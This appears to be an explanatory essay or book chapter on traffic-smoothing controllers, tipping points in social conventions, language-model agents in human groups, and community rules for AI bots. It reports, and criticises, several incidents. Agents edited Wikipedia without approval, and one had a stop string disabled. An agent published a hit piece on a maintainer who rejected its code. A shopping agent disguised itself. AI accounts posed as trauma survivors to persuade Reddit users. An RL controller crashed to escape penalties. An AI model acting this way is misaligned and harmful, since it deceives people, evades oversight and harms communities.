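Simulations can include cut-ins, but only as accurately as someone has modelled them. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a function, fitted to data from Interstate 24, that gives the probability of a cut-in from the size of the gap and the speed of the car ahead. The researchers added cut-ins only when they evaluated their controllers, so the controllers could not learn to discourage them during training.

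One compromise is to accept smaller gaps. The main program on Interstate 24 could choose among the cruise control's three existing gap settings, the longest of which was about two seconds, or 30 metres at 15 metres per second. It could also open more room by lowering the car's top speed. A car that keeps smaller gaps looks more normal to other drivers, but it has to brake with everyone else in the larger waves.

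Slowing down early can also start a new wave further back. He and colleagues describe a Dutch trial, reported in 2010, that used electronic speed limits on 14 kilometres of the A12 freeway to reduce the traffic flowing into existing waves. The lower limits cleared some waves but set off new ones in at least one case. Some computer models have drivers so steady that these secondary waves never form, and simulations using those models will make any smoothing method look better than it is.

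He and colleagues also point out that a vehicle can hold back traffic without automation, as California's police do in a traffic break. But a private car in one lane lacks the authority of the police, and other drivers can go round it.

### How much is there to save?

Ji and colleagues tried to work out how much smoothing could achieve on a real freeway if it went well. They took nine weeks of weekday morning traffic on Interstate 24 from 2024 and reconstructed more than 500,000 journeys from the recorded speeds. For each journey they calculated a smoother version with the same start, finish and travel time. If x is the original car's position and y is the smoother car's, they required that at every moment

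0 ≤ x − y ≤ 0.1 miles

The smoother car can therefore never get ahead of the real one, because that would mean driving through the traffic in front, or fall more than about 160 metres behind it. Within those limits, the calculation keeps the smoother car's speed as close as possible to the journey's average and avoids abrupt acceleration. The US Environmental Protection Agency's emissions model then estimates the pollution from both versions of the journey.

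For ordinary cars, carbon dioxide fell by 9.8% to 14.1%, depending on the lane, and nitrogen oxides by 29% to 36%. When the gap was capped at 32 metres, carbon dioxide still fell by 6% to 11%, so most of that saving does not require the huge gaps that other drivers want to cut into.

These figures are estimates of potential savings. The calculation uses the whole journey, including waves that a real car could not yet know about, and assumes that no one cuts in. It also treats each vehicle separately, so it leaves out any benefit to the vehicles behind, which could make the true potential larger. The average daily saving ranged from about 2.5% to 17.5% and was lowest on a day when an incident had closed several lanes. Smoothing helps least in the worst jams, where a car would have to hang back unreasonably far to avoid stopping.

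Greatly reducing traffic waves can save little fuel. *Traffic smoothing through automated vehicle control with optimal parameter selection* (Wang, 2025) reports a controller that cut speed swings in a line of ten vehicles by up to 47%, but fuel use by at most 2.7%. The 40% fuel saving on the circular track is therefore probably far too high an estimate for a freeway.

### Machines that add a little noise

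Steady machines help in traffic, but some groups have the opposite problem because everyone settles on a choice too early. Shirado and Christakis (2017) studied this in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*. They placed people in online networks of 20 players and asked each to choose one of three colours. Each group had five minutes to arrange its colours so that no two connected players had the same one. Players could see only their neighbours' colours.

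A smaller puzzle with two colours shows how such a group gets stuck. Ann and Bob are connected, and both are green. Each also has two other neighbours, who are red and have no other connections. Only one pair clashes, but if Ann turns red she will clash with two people instead of one, and Bob is in the same position. Their other neighbours have no clashes and no reason to move. The group can solve the puzzle only if someone makes a move that temporarily adds clashes. If Ann turns red, her two red neighbours will want to switch to green, and once they do the puzzle is solved.

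In many of the sessions, three of the 20 players were bots. A bot normally chose the colour that clashed with the fewest neighbours, but some versions chose at random 10% or 30% of the time. Depending on the session, the bots sat in the centre of the network, at its edge or in random positions. Bots in central positions that chose at random 10% of the time gave the clearest improvement. The median time to a solution fell by 55.6%, from about 232 seconds in groups made up only of people to 103 seconds in groups with these bots.

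The amount of noise matters because a bot that never varies can get stuck like Ann, while one that varies too often keeps disrupting arrangements that already work. The benefit also spread beyond the bots' neighbours, because people went on to resolve clashes among themselves. Experiments on changing conventions address more directly whether people keep behaving differently once the machines have gone.

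Machines should not generally behave a little randomly. A car that changed speed at random, for example, would start traffic waves. A designer first has to know whether the group fails because people overreact or because they settle too soon, since the two problems call for opposite remedies. The colouring game was also unusually forgiving. All the players wanted the same result, and a bad choice delayed them by a few seconds, whereas an employee who did the wrong thing one time in ten might lose a customer or injure somebody. The game's three machines also made up 15% of its 20 players, well above the share of controlled cars on Interstate 24.

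### Who pays for smoother traffic?

Players in the colouring game succeeded or failed together, but on a road, most of the benefit of smoothing traffic goes to people other than the owner of the car that does it. When Jang and colleagues trained their software in simulation, they first rewarded the program for saving its own car's fuel. It opened enormous gaps or crashed, which ended the penalties. In a later version, some programs did save fuel for their own car, but the traffic as a whole used no less. Fuel economy across the traffic improved only after the researchers also counted the fuel used by the 24 cars behind and made the program look further ahead. It then rose by 20%.

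The controlled car also improved, by 27%, so its owner would get something in return. But the owner gets only one of the 25 shares of the saving. Suppose smoothing saves each of the 25 cars 10 cents of fuel on a trip and costs the owner 50 cents in equipment and irritation. The group gains a net 2 dollars, but the owner loses 40 cents and so has a good reason to switch the system off.

The drivers behind may not welcome this either. In the earlier example, the steady car was never more than 25 metres further back than a car that kept closing the gap, or just over three seconds at its speed. A driver behind it can see the 25 empty metres but can't tell that the steady car prevented a jam. Some will tailgate or change lanes, and both can be dangerous. Still, a car that holds the average speed is not exploiting these drivers by the standards applied earlier to cars that plan around one driver's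 response. It delays them by a few seconds at most, and they get most of the benefit. This defence is much weaker for a car that misjudges the average speed and holds up a whole lane without any benefit.

Trucks may be the best place to start. Ji and colleagues estimate that smoothing could cut carbon dioxide emissions from two kinds of heavy truck by about 26% and 32%, more than twice the figure for cars. In their model, fuel use falls by the same percentages. A haulage company pays for that fuel and employs trained drivers, so it could profit from smoothing even if it ignored the benefit to the traffic behind. Trucks are also more common in the right-hand lanes, where the potential savings are larger.

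For private cars, carmakers' choices may matter more than drivers'. Millions of people already drive with adaptive cruise control, which carmakers design mainly for safety and comfort, as Lee and colleagues point out. Shen and colleagues add that, in most simulation studies, these systems let a road carry more cars but may make jams worse. Owners never chose that effect and probably don't know about it. Regulators could require new systems to damp traffic waves, much as they already limit exhaust fumes, so that the benefit wouldn't depend on volunteers.

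## How many AI agents does it take to change a convention?

A car can smooth traffic without changing other drivers' habits. Changing a convention is harder because people have to keep up the new habit among themselves, and nobody gains by switching until enough others have switched. The tipping point is the share of a group that must adopt a new convention before the rest follow.

### The tipping point in the game of A and B

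In the game of A and B, matching on A pays each player 2, matching on B pays 3 and a mismatch pays nothing. Suppose that a share p of the town chooses B. A player can then expect, on average,

2(1 − p) from choosing A

3p from choosing B

B is the better choice when

3p > 2(1 − p), which means p > 2/5

Once more than 40% of the town plays B, everyone else does better by switching, and each person who switches makes B more attractive to the rest. Below 40%, the same process moves people back to A. In general, if A has a payoff of a and B has a payoff of b, the tipping point is a/(a + b). It would be 50% if the payoffs were equal, and 20% if B's payoff were 8.

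This formula assumes that both players get nothing when their choices don't match. Suppose instead that A is a safe choice that yields 2 whatever the other player does. B is then better only when 3p > 2, so the tipping point rises to two-thirds, even though everyone would still prefer a town where everyone plays B.

Agents that push for B also leave people worse off until the town switches to B. If they make up 20% of the players, someone who plays A averages 1.6 points a meeting instead of 2 for as long as the agents stay. If they make up 45%, that average falls to 1.1, but people soon switch and then earn 3. Adding too few agents to change a convention can therefore do more harm than adding none or adding enough.

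### Short memories and occasional mistakes

Nobody in a real town knows p. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), the economist Peyton Young modelled players who choose the best reply to incomplete information about what others have done and occasionally make mistakes.

Suppose that agents who always play B make up 20% of the town, half the tipping point. Everyone else goes by the last five players they met and switches to B only if more than 40% of them played it, which means at least three of the five. About 6% of people see that many by chance. Once those people play B too, B's share rises to about 25%, and 10% of people now see at least three Bs. The share keeps rising until the whole town plays B. If people go by their last 20 meetings instead, they have to see at least nine Bs before they switch. Only about 1% do, so B's share settles at around 21% and the town stays with A.

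People's mistakes reduce the number of agents needed to change a convention. If people choose at random one time in ten, 5% of their choices are B before any agent arrives. Mistakes also make the tipping point less exact, because a long enough run of them can push a town past it without any agents. *Evolution of Social Conventions*, a 2011 course chapter on Young's model, simulates a society whose members remember only its last two meetings and choose at random 10% of the time. The society keeps to one convention for long stretches, then switches to the other when a few mistakes happen close together.

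Young showed that when mistakes are very rare, a society typically spends almost all its time on one convention in the long run. In the game of A and B, that convention is B, because it takes 40% of the town to move people from A to B but 60% to move them back. In the version where A is safe, the convention is A. Young (2015) points out in *The Evolution of Social Norms* that the convention this process favours need not be the best for everybody. The long run can also take a very long time to arrive. Footbinding lasted many centuries in China, then almost disappeared within a generation.

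### A committed quarter

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested the idea on 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players met a random partner, saw a photograph of a face and typed a name for it. Both partners gained 10 cents if their names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Players saw only their own partners' answers. Every group soon settled on a single name. Then a few confederates working for the researchers all began typing the same new name and kept doing so until the end.

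In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the players, only 6% of the other players, on average, were using the new name by the last round. In the five groups where confederates made up between 25% and 31%, between 72% and 100% of the other players adopted it. In one matched pair of groups, the new name caught on only in the group with one more confederate.

Both names paid the same, so the simple formula puts the tipping point at 50%. Memory explains most of the gap. The rule that players choose the name they have seen most often in about their last 12 meetings predicted 80% of their choices. When simulated players follow this rule, the tipping point is about 24%. It falls to a little over 10% if they remember four meetings and rises to 40% if they remember 100.

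Even fewer agents are needed when the new convention is better than the old one. In simulations described in Centola and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), less than 10% of the group was enough to change the convention when the new one was worth twice as much as the old one. In the game of A and B, B is worth one and a half times as much as A, so the tipping point for players with similar memories should be between 10% and 24%.

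Centola and colleagues warn that the tipping point is not always 25%. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so even in this game the experiment only narrows the tipping point to that range. The players also had no attachment to the name they had settled on minutes earlier, whereas people often defend habits they have had for years.

### Counting meetings

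The share that matters is agents' share of the encounters a person has, and an agent can have many more encounters than a person does. Suppose that 2 of every 100 cars are driverless taxis, each on the road for 15 hours a day, and the other 98 are private cars, each driven for one hour. The taxis then account for 30 of the 128 hours of driving, or 23%. Waymo's cars make up far less of the traffic in the cities they serve, but a chatbot that answers most of a company's customers could easily exceed that share.

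However, these calculations assume that people treat every partner alike. If they can tell agents from people, they can play B with the agents and A with one another. Everyone then matches at every meeting, and people keep their own convention however many agents arrive. Drivers can see that a car is a Waymo, so they may learn how Waymos behave at a four-way stop without changing what they expect of anyone else. Centola's players could not tell who was a confederate.

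### Agents and people name a shape

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put language models into groups that did not yet have a convention. Each group had 24 players and played 40 rounds. In each round, every player and a random partner looked at the same tangram (an abstract figure built from flat geometric pieces), and each wrote one English sentence describing it. The partners then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. This score determined their pay. The human players came from Chinese universities and knew that a partner might be an AI agent, but not how many agents there were. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a fairly small model from Alibaba that can interpret images.

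The researchers measured agreement as the average similarity between the players' final sentences, where 1 means identical.

| Share of agents | People | Agents | Final agreement | Compared with the all-human group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.751 | 8.0% higher |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 | 23.1% lower |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.594 | 14.5% lower |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 | 4.3% higher |

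Members agreed well with one another in both the group with the fewest agents and the group with the most, but the two groups settled on very different descriptions. With three agents, the group's common words included "rabbit" and "sit". With 18, they included "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". Another language model rated how much the final descriptions likened the figure to something real, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with 18. The group with 18 agents also stopped describing the figure as doing anything. Its convention is probably less useful, because people find a label like "the sitting rabbit" easier to remember and reuse than a list of shapes.

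Chen and colleagues also measured how far people and agents had moved towards each other's first descriptions. In the groups with eight or more agents, people moved significantly further than agents did. With 12.5% agents, the agents seem to have moved further, but there were only three of them, and the difference was not statistically significant. There is therefore very little evidence for the claim that a few agents help people to reach a convention of their own.

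Part of the dip in the middle comes from the number of mixed pairs. If people always agreed with each other and agents did too, but people and agents never agreed, agreement would be lowest where the most pairs were mixed. Three agents among 24 players make 63 mixed pairs out of 276, or 23%. Eight agents raise this to 46%, 12 to 52%, and 18 bring it back down to 39%. The half-and-half group should therefore have agreed least, but the group with eight agents did. People in the half-and-half group may already have been giving way to the agents.

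It may also have been chance because, judging by the number of participants, there was only one group for each share of agents. Which convention a group settles on depends partly on who meets early, so a second group with three agents might have agreed less than the all-human group. The study's significance tests compare players within these groups, so they cannot rule out chance. The drop with eight agents is more credible because it is larger and because two further groups of 16 people and eight agents also agreed poorly.

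### Why people moved towards the agents

Before anyone had seen a partner's answer, the agents' descriptions were far more alike than people's, because the same model produced them all. In the first 20 rounds, agents also adopted less of their partners' wording than people did. People who copied their partners kept returning to much the same geometric description, while agents that copied people encountered a different idea each time.

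This gave each agent more influence than each person. With eight agents in the group, the agents scored 0.607 for introducing the words that lasted, adjusted for their numbers. A score of 0.5 would mean that agents and people contributed equally per head, so each agent contributed about as much as one and a half people. With 18 agents, every idea that lasted had spread through the agents first.

To test this explanation, the researchers ran the two further groups with eight agents. In one, they told the agents to keep their wording as consistent as possible. Agreement fell by another 9.6%, but the agents' influence over the group's ideas, relative to their influence over its words, more than doubled. In the other, they told the agents to imitate their partners. Agreement did not change significantly, and the agents' relative influence over ideas fell by 43%.

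The eight stubborn agents made up a third of their group, well above the quarter that was enough for Centola's confederates, but they did not win the group over. One likely reason is that people lost less by holding out. A player who typed the wrong name in Centola's game lost money, whereas in the agents' game a sentence that partly resembled the partner's still earned something. The confederates also all used exactly the same word, but the agents did not.

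A third test kept eight agents but used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and agreement rose from 0.534 to 0.725. Chen and colleagues explain that the smaller model could not keep its descriptions consistent from round to round, so people converged among themselves. The agreement score covers all 24 players, so the agents probably also ended up close to the people. A more capable agent can be worse for a group's agreement, but two models from one family are too few to tell whether this holds for today's much stronger models.

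People somewhat resisted descriptions they thought came from an AI. After the game, each person reviewed nine of their own rounds, guessed whether the partner had been an AI, and rated their willingness to adopt the partner's description. On a five-point scale, willingness was 0.46 lower when they believed the partner was an AI. It was higher when the description was close to what the rest of the group was writing, and agents write more of that as their number grows. In the group with 18 agents, people were instead more willing to adopt a description if they thought it came from an AI, yet they were less happy with the group's final description than people in the group with three agents. The 18-agent group included only six people, though. People may also have guessed "AI" because a description was geometric, so some of the resistance may have been to the wording rather than its source.

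Most participants were probably writing in a second language, which could have made them more likely to copy an agent's fluent English. None of these groups had a convention when the agents joined, so the study shows how agents influence a new convention, but not whether they could overturn one that people already rely on.

### Groups made only of language models

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play a naming game with one another. The models settled on shared names without central direction, and a minority committed to a different name could overturn them. The share of committed agents needed depended heavily on which name was established and which one they were promoting. Some names gave way without any committed agents, while others changed only when committed agents were a majority. A threshold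 measured for one pair of conventions therefore doesn't reliably predict the threshold for another.

Critics objected that the models might only have been repeating what they had read about such experiments in training. The team responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). The objection matters less in a mixed group, because people respond to what an agent does, regardless of where it learned to do it. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) add in *Indirect tipping* that it can sometimes be easier to move a group of language models to a new convention through an intermediate one.

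### Weakening a convention by accident

A machine can also change a convention without outnumbering anyone, by changing what people gain from it. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 300 people drive small robot cars over the internet. Two cars started at opposite ends of a single road, and each driver earned up to $1.50 a round, depending on how quickly they reached the other end. A car that left the road lost 75% of its speed, so each driver wanted the other to swerve. Every pair played ten rounds, which gave them time to start taking turns.

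Some cars automatically braked when they got close to the other car, some automatically steered off the road at the last moment, and some did both. Half the pairs in the main experiment could also send two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!". The table shows the share of rounds in which drivers took turns giving way.

| Driving assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
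| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic steering had this effect because it changed the payoffs. Suppose a driver earns 10 points for a clear run and loses 4 of them by swerving by hand. Two drivers who both keep going crash and get nothing, while two who take turns swerving average 8. Now suppose automatic steering swerves both cars at the last moment, and each driver loses 3 points. A driver who keeps going gets 7 if the other does the same and 10 if the other swerves, whereas a driver who swerves by hand gets 6 either way. Neither has any reason to give way, so they stop taking turns and each gets 7 instead of averaging 8.

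In the experiment, though, drivers with automatic steering earned more than any others, including those who had managed to take turns, and crashed less often than drivers without assistance. Losing the habit of taking turns did not cost them money, and a safety engineer might reasonably call this a success. The cars with both systems are a clearer case of harm. Their automatic swerve cost more than swerving by hand, so drivers would have earned the most by taking turns, but they rarely did, even when they could send messages.

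The effect also seemed to persist after the automatic steering was switched off. Fifteen pairs drove with it for five rounds and then without it for five. They did not give way significantly more often in the last five rounds, even though they could now crash head-on. Pairs who switched from manual driving to automatic steering adjusted quickly. With so few pairs and only five rounds, the experiment could easily have missed a slow return to taking turns. *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) later found the same shift towards self-interest under automatic steering in another 120 pairs, some of whom drove virtual cars.

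Automatic braking gave drivers more time but left the decision to them, and one driver gave way to the other more often than without it. A designer who wants to preserve a useful convention should therefore check whether a safety feature still leaves people a reason to follow that convention.

### Words that spread from language models

Language models may already be changing how people talk. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, a 2026 review, describes an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks. Words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release. The analysts estimated how often people would have used these words without ChatGPT and attributed the rise to it.

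Some of these speakers may have been reading out text that a model wrote. According to the same review, models helped to write at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and a speaker can prepare a talk the same way. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) therefore examines 22 million words of unscripted podcast conversation, where people are more likely to choose their own words, and finds the same drift towards the models' vocabulary. This is better evidence that people's own habits are changing, although vocabulary also shifts for other reasons, and a speaker may have picked up "delve" from another person.

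People seem to adapt their style to language models about as much as they adapt to other people. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, found this in real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages, and also found that the model adapted to its users far more than a person would.

This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that agents change less than people do, because a chatbot that has adapted to one user usually starts the next conversation with its old vocabulary. It can therefore defer to everyone it talks to and still pull them all in the same direction. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, observed that enough people departing from a convention in the same direction can change it for a whole society, even if they never coordinate. Copies of one model depart in the same direction without anybody planning it. The review also mentions a study of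 one of Meta's Llama models that links the overused words to training on human feedback. If that link is right, the tastes of the people who rated the model's answers may now be influencing people who have never used it.

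## What do online communities expect of AI agents?

A language model that follows the same manners in every online forum will soon break some community's rules, because communities disagree about what good manners are.

### One comment, a hundred forums

The discussion site Reddit has more than a million communities called subreddits, each with its own moderators. Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018) studied 100,000 of them in *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance* and found that their written rules shared some features but also varied by community. About half of all subreddits had no written rules.

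In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) looked for unwritten rules in 2.8 million comments that the moderators of 100 popular subreddits had removed over ten months. For each subreddit, they trained a program to predict which comments its moderators would remove. They then ran every comment through all 100 programs to estimate whether the other subreddits' moderators would have removed it too.

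Only a few norms applied almost everywhere. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) counts eight, based on comments that at least 85 of the 100 programs would have removed. They include norms against personal attacks, racist or homophobic abuse and pornographic links. Other norms held only in some groups of subreddits. Moderators in one group removed comments that only said thanks or acknowledged a good point, which are things polite chatbots often do. On r/AskScience, explaining a new discovery with high-school science broke a norm.

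These results describe what moderators enforce, which may not be what members want. One of the eight near-universal offences was abusing or criticising moderators, and members probably did not ask for a rule against that.

The study also shows why an agent cannot learn a forum's norms just by reading it. Reddit blanks out the text of removed comments, so the researchers had to save comments as they appeared and check a day later which were gone. An agent that arrives afterwards sees only the comments that remain. If it notices that nobody says thanks, it can't tell whether moderators forbid it or people just don't bother, but it could find out by asking a moderator.

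### How Wikipedia admits a bot

Wikipedia has had bots since 2002, and its volunteers have worked out a detailed way to admit them. Wikipedia's bot policy, in a version from 2024, sets out these steps for the English-language site:

1. **Request.** The operator, who should be an editor in good standing, creates a separate account for the bot. The request describes the task, how fast the bot will run and the evidence that other editors want the work done.
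2. **Trial.** The Bot Approvals Group, a team of technically skilled volunteers, usually allows a short supervised trial. The operator checks the edits and repairs any mistakes, and other editors can comment.
3. **Approval.** The group approves the bot for that task only. A completely new task usually needs another request.
4. **Identification.** The account's name must make clear that it is automated, usually by ending in "Bot". Its user page identifies the operator's account, and the operator has to answer complaints and repair damage.
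5. **Shutdown.** Many bots have a stop button that other editors can press. Administrators can also block a bot that has no approval or goes beyond it.

The policy quotes an editor who compares approval to a driving licence, because people who drive without one get into trouble even if they drive well.

A bot normally may not make more than 20 edits a minute without explicit permission. At that rate, a volunteer who needs 30 seconds to check each edit would take ten hours to review one hour of the bot's work. The policy also generally forbids unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, including spelling corrections. A misspelling inside a quotation, for example, may be deliberate.

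### Wikipedia's rules for language models

Wikipedia's editors have become stricter about machine-written text, even though language models handle context much better than simple scripts. A November 2025 guideline, quoted by Willison (2025), said only that editors should not use language models to create new articles from scratch. In March 2026 the editors extended the ban to generating or rewriting any article text. Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to 'generate or rewrite' articles* (2026) reports that they can still use models to copy-edit their own writing and to translate. The vote was 40 to 2, according to ACS, and the ban was still in force in October, when IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) appeared.

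The guideline's stated reason is that machine-written text often violates Wikipedia's content policies, which require reliable sources that readers can check. Wikipedia cofounder Jimmy Wales said in 2026 that newer models invent facts less often but the problem remains "very, very bad" (AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*). He thought agents could help by alerting editors to niche news, as long as they did not edit directly.

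The ban inevitably excludes some accurate text. The best argument for it is that a model can write an article in a minute, while a volunteer might need an hour to look up its references. Better models make fewer errors, but a volunteer still has to check every reference to find them.

The new rule came soon after a dispute with an agent called TomWikiAssist. It ran on Anthropic's Claude and OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its own. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the agent wrote several articles in early March 2026 before patrollers recognised the style. When they raised this with the agent, it admitted being an AI agent and wrote on its user page that it took responsibility for checking its work. An editor blocked it. It later used its talk page to accuse another editor of harassment, partly for posting a string of characters designed to make Claude stop.

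According to Gizmodo, the agent wrote in a blog post that the block was fair because it had not applied for approval, but protested that its edits "were cited and accurate". By the logic of the driving licence, accurate edits do not excuse the lack of approval. The promise to take responsibility also meant little, because an agent has nothing to lose by breaking it. Its operator did have something to lose, but he had only told it to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026).

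The string of characters stopped the agent the first time but not the second. An editor found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code in between. A stop button that the operator can disable helps against accidents, but the community also needs a block under its own control.

On October 5, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, published an investigation into a larger case, involving agents that it believes OpenAI operated. Greig reports in *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026) that the agents edited its wikis without approval and tried and failed to break into a note-taking tool. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) adds that almost all the edits were tests in "sandbox" areas. English Wikipedia's policy allows a very small number of test edits there without approval, so many of these may have been minor breaches at most. A few other edits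 changed the settings of a citation tool, and the Foundation suspects that the changes were an attempt to use the tool to fetch data from other sites.

The Foundation found no sign that the agents had compromised its systems, but it still had to spend time investigating. It asked AI companies to make their agents easy to identify. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's questions. Greig reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in an interview the same day that people should put up with some harm in return for what AI offers. Even if that is right in general, it does not explain why Wikipedia's volunteers should do the cleaning up. OpenAI also confirmed an earlier incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki, only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026).

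### When a maintainer refuses an agent's code

Open-source projects publish their code and let strangers propose changes, which volunteers called maintainers accept or reject. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent proposed a change meant to speed up Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, turned it down because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers. The agent then published an article that defended its code and accused him of discrimination and hypocrisy. It later apologised, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*.

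The agent argued that a project should judge code by its quality and not by who wrote it. Many programmers would agree, and the principle is a good one for most changes. But Matplotlib had set this task aside for a beginner to learn from, so even a perfect solution from a machine would have defeated its purpose. The article attacking Shambaugh was worse than the mistake about the task. A person who publicly attacks a maintainer risks their own reputation, but this agent's operator was anonymous, so nearly all the harm from the quarrel fell on Shambaugh.

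Some people who run agents do not realise that a community's rules apply to them. Libera.Chat, a chat network popular with open-source projects, requires bots to have permission from a channel's operators before they join. Its staff also assume that a language model may at any time do anything its software allows. *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) reports that people kept connecting OpenClaw agents anyway, and that several sent emails suggesting they thought the policy did not cover them. The ban was clear only from reading several policies together, so some of the confusion was probably honest.

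In the discussion of Bitcoin Core's *Add AI policy* (2026), one commenter suggested adding a file of instructions for AI tools, since a tool may not have been given a policy that its user has read. Such a file would take little effort to add and could help. Coding agents followed the conventions of Hanabi much better once they had a written description, and a project's rules are usually simpler than a Hanabi convention like the finesse. But the file helps only if the agent reads and follows it.

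### A notice that bots can ignore

Websites have relied on a file of this kind since the 1990s. Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed in 1994 that a site's owner should put a text file called robots.txt at a standard address. It might contain these two lines:

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /drafts/

A crawler is a program that collects web pages automatically. A well-behaved crawler called ExampleBot first reads the site's robots.txt file, then stays out of the drafts folder, which the file lists as off limits. Compliance is voluntary. The server will still send those pages to any program that requests them, unless the owner blocks it by other means, and each program reports its own name, which may be false.

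The name and format of the file are a convention in Lewis's sense, because any others would have worked as well if everybody had adopted them. Obeying the file is closer to a social norm, because an operator who wants the drafts gains by taking them whether or not other crawlers obey.

If enough crawlers ignore robots.txt, site owners will put their pages behind logins, and the crawlers that obeyed will lose access too. The Wikimedia Foundation reported that automated traffic raised its bandwidth use by 50% between 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's agents made millions of requests to Wikimedia's sites, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May 2026. Site owners can help by offering crawlers a better way to get the data. Wikipedia's bot policy forbids bots to download large parts of the site page by page, but directs their operators to complete copies of the database.

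AI agents have also made it less clear which programs the file applies to. Koster had crawlers in mind, and some AI companies argue that an agent fetching a single page at a user's request is more like a web browser.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon and the AI search company Perplexity have taken a similar disagreement to court. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon sued in November 2025, saying that Comet disguised itself as an ordinary browser, and that shopping agents should identify themselves and respect a shop's decision to refuse them. Perplexity replied that the agent works for the customer and should be allowed to do whatever the customer may do.

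A judge temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on August 4. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). It reasoned that the user, not the tool, accesses the site (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The judges also said that a ban would "impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*).

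Amazon called Perplexity's AI agent "uniquely reckless" and asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On September 10 the court left the ruling in place, so the agent may continue shopping on Amazon, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The court was deciding only whether to keep a temporary ban, and the lawsuit could still end differently, so Rijo goes a little too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar agents like this one. The ruling also does not make it good behaviour for an agent to hide what it is. People who send an assistant to a shop are responsible for what it does, but the shop can still ask it to follow the shop's rules.

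Amazon's wish to keep agents out also deserves less weight than Wikipedia's. Amazon earns money from advertisements that a shopping agent may ignore, and customers who would benefit from the agent had no say in the decision. Wikipedia's editors voted on a rule that protects their own unpaid work.

### Secret persuaders on r/changemyview

Members of the subreddit r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments there. In some comments, the AI posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. In one version of the experiment, before the AI tried to persuade someone, another model guessed that person's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts.

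The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. The subreddit's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators objected that nobody had agreed to take part. The researchers answered that telling people would have spoiled the test, that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that the public needed to know how persuasive such accounts could be. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

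According to a draft of the results, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. Invented life stories may account for some of that difference, so the figure is weak evidence of how persuasive an honest agent would be.

The researchers were right that the question matters and that people behave differently when they know which comments come from a machine. But they could have recruited volunteers and told them that some comments would come from AI, without saying which, much as Chen and colleagues did in their tangram game. The experiment would have been less realistic, but it would not have required lying to people who were discussing their real opinions.

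### Could better cooperation justify concealment?

The strongest evidence in favour of concealment comes from an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019). They had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot, and told them either truthfully or falsely which it was. Bots won more cooperation than human players did, but only when their partners thought they were human. When people knew they were playing a bot, experience of its cooperation did not overcome their bias against it.

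The lie might seem to have benefited the people who believed it, since both players in a prisoner's dilemma earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. On this view, a "bot" label gives people a reason to act on a prejudice that costs them money.

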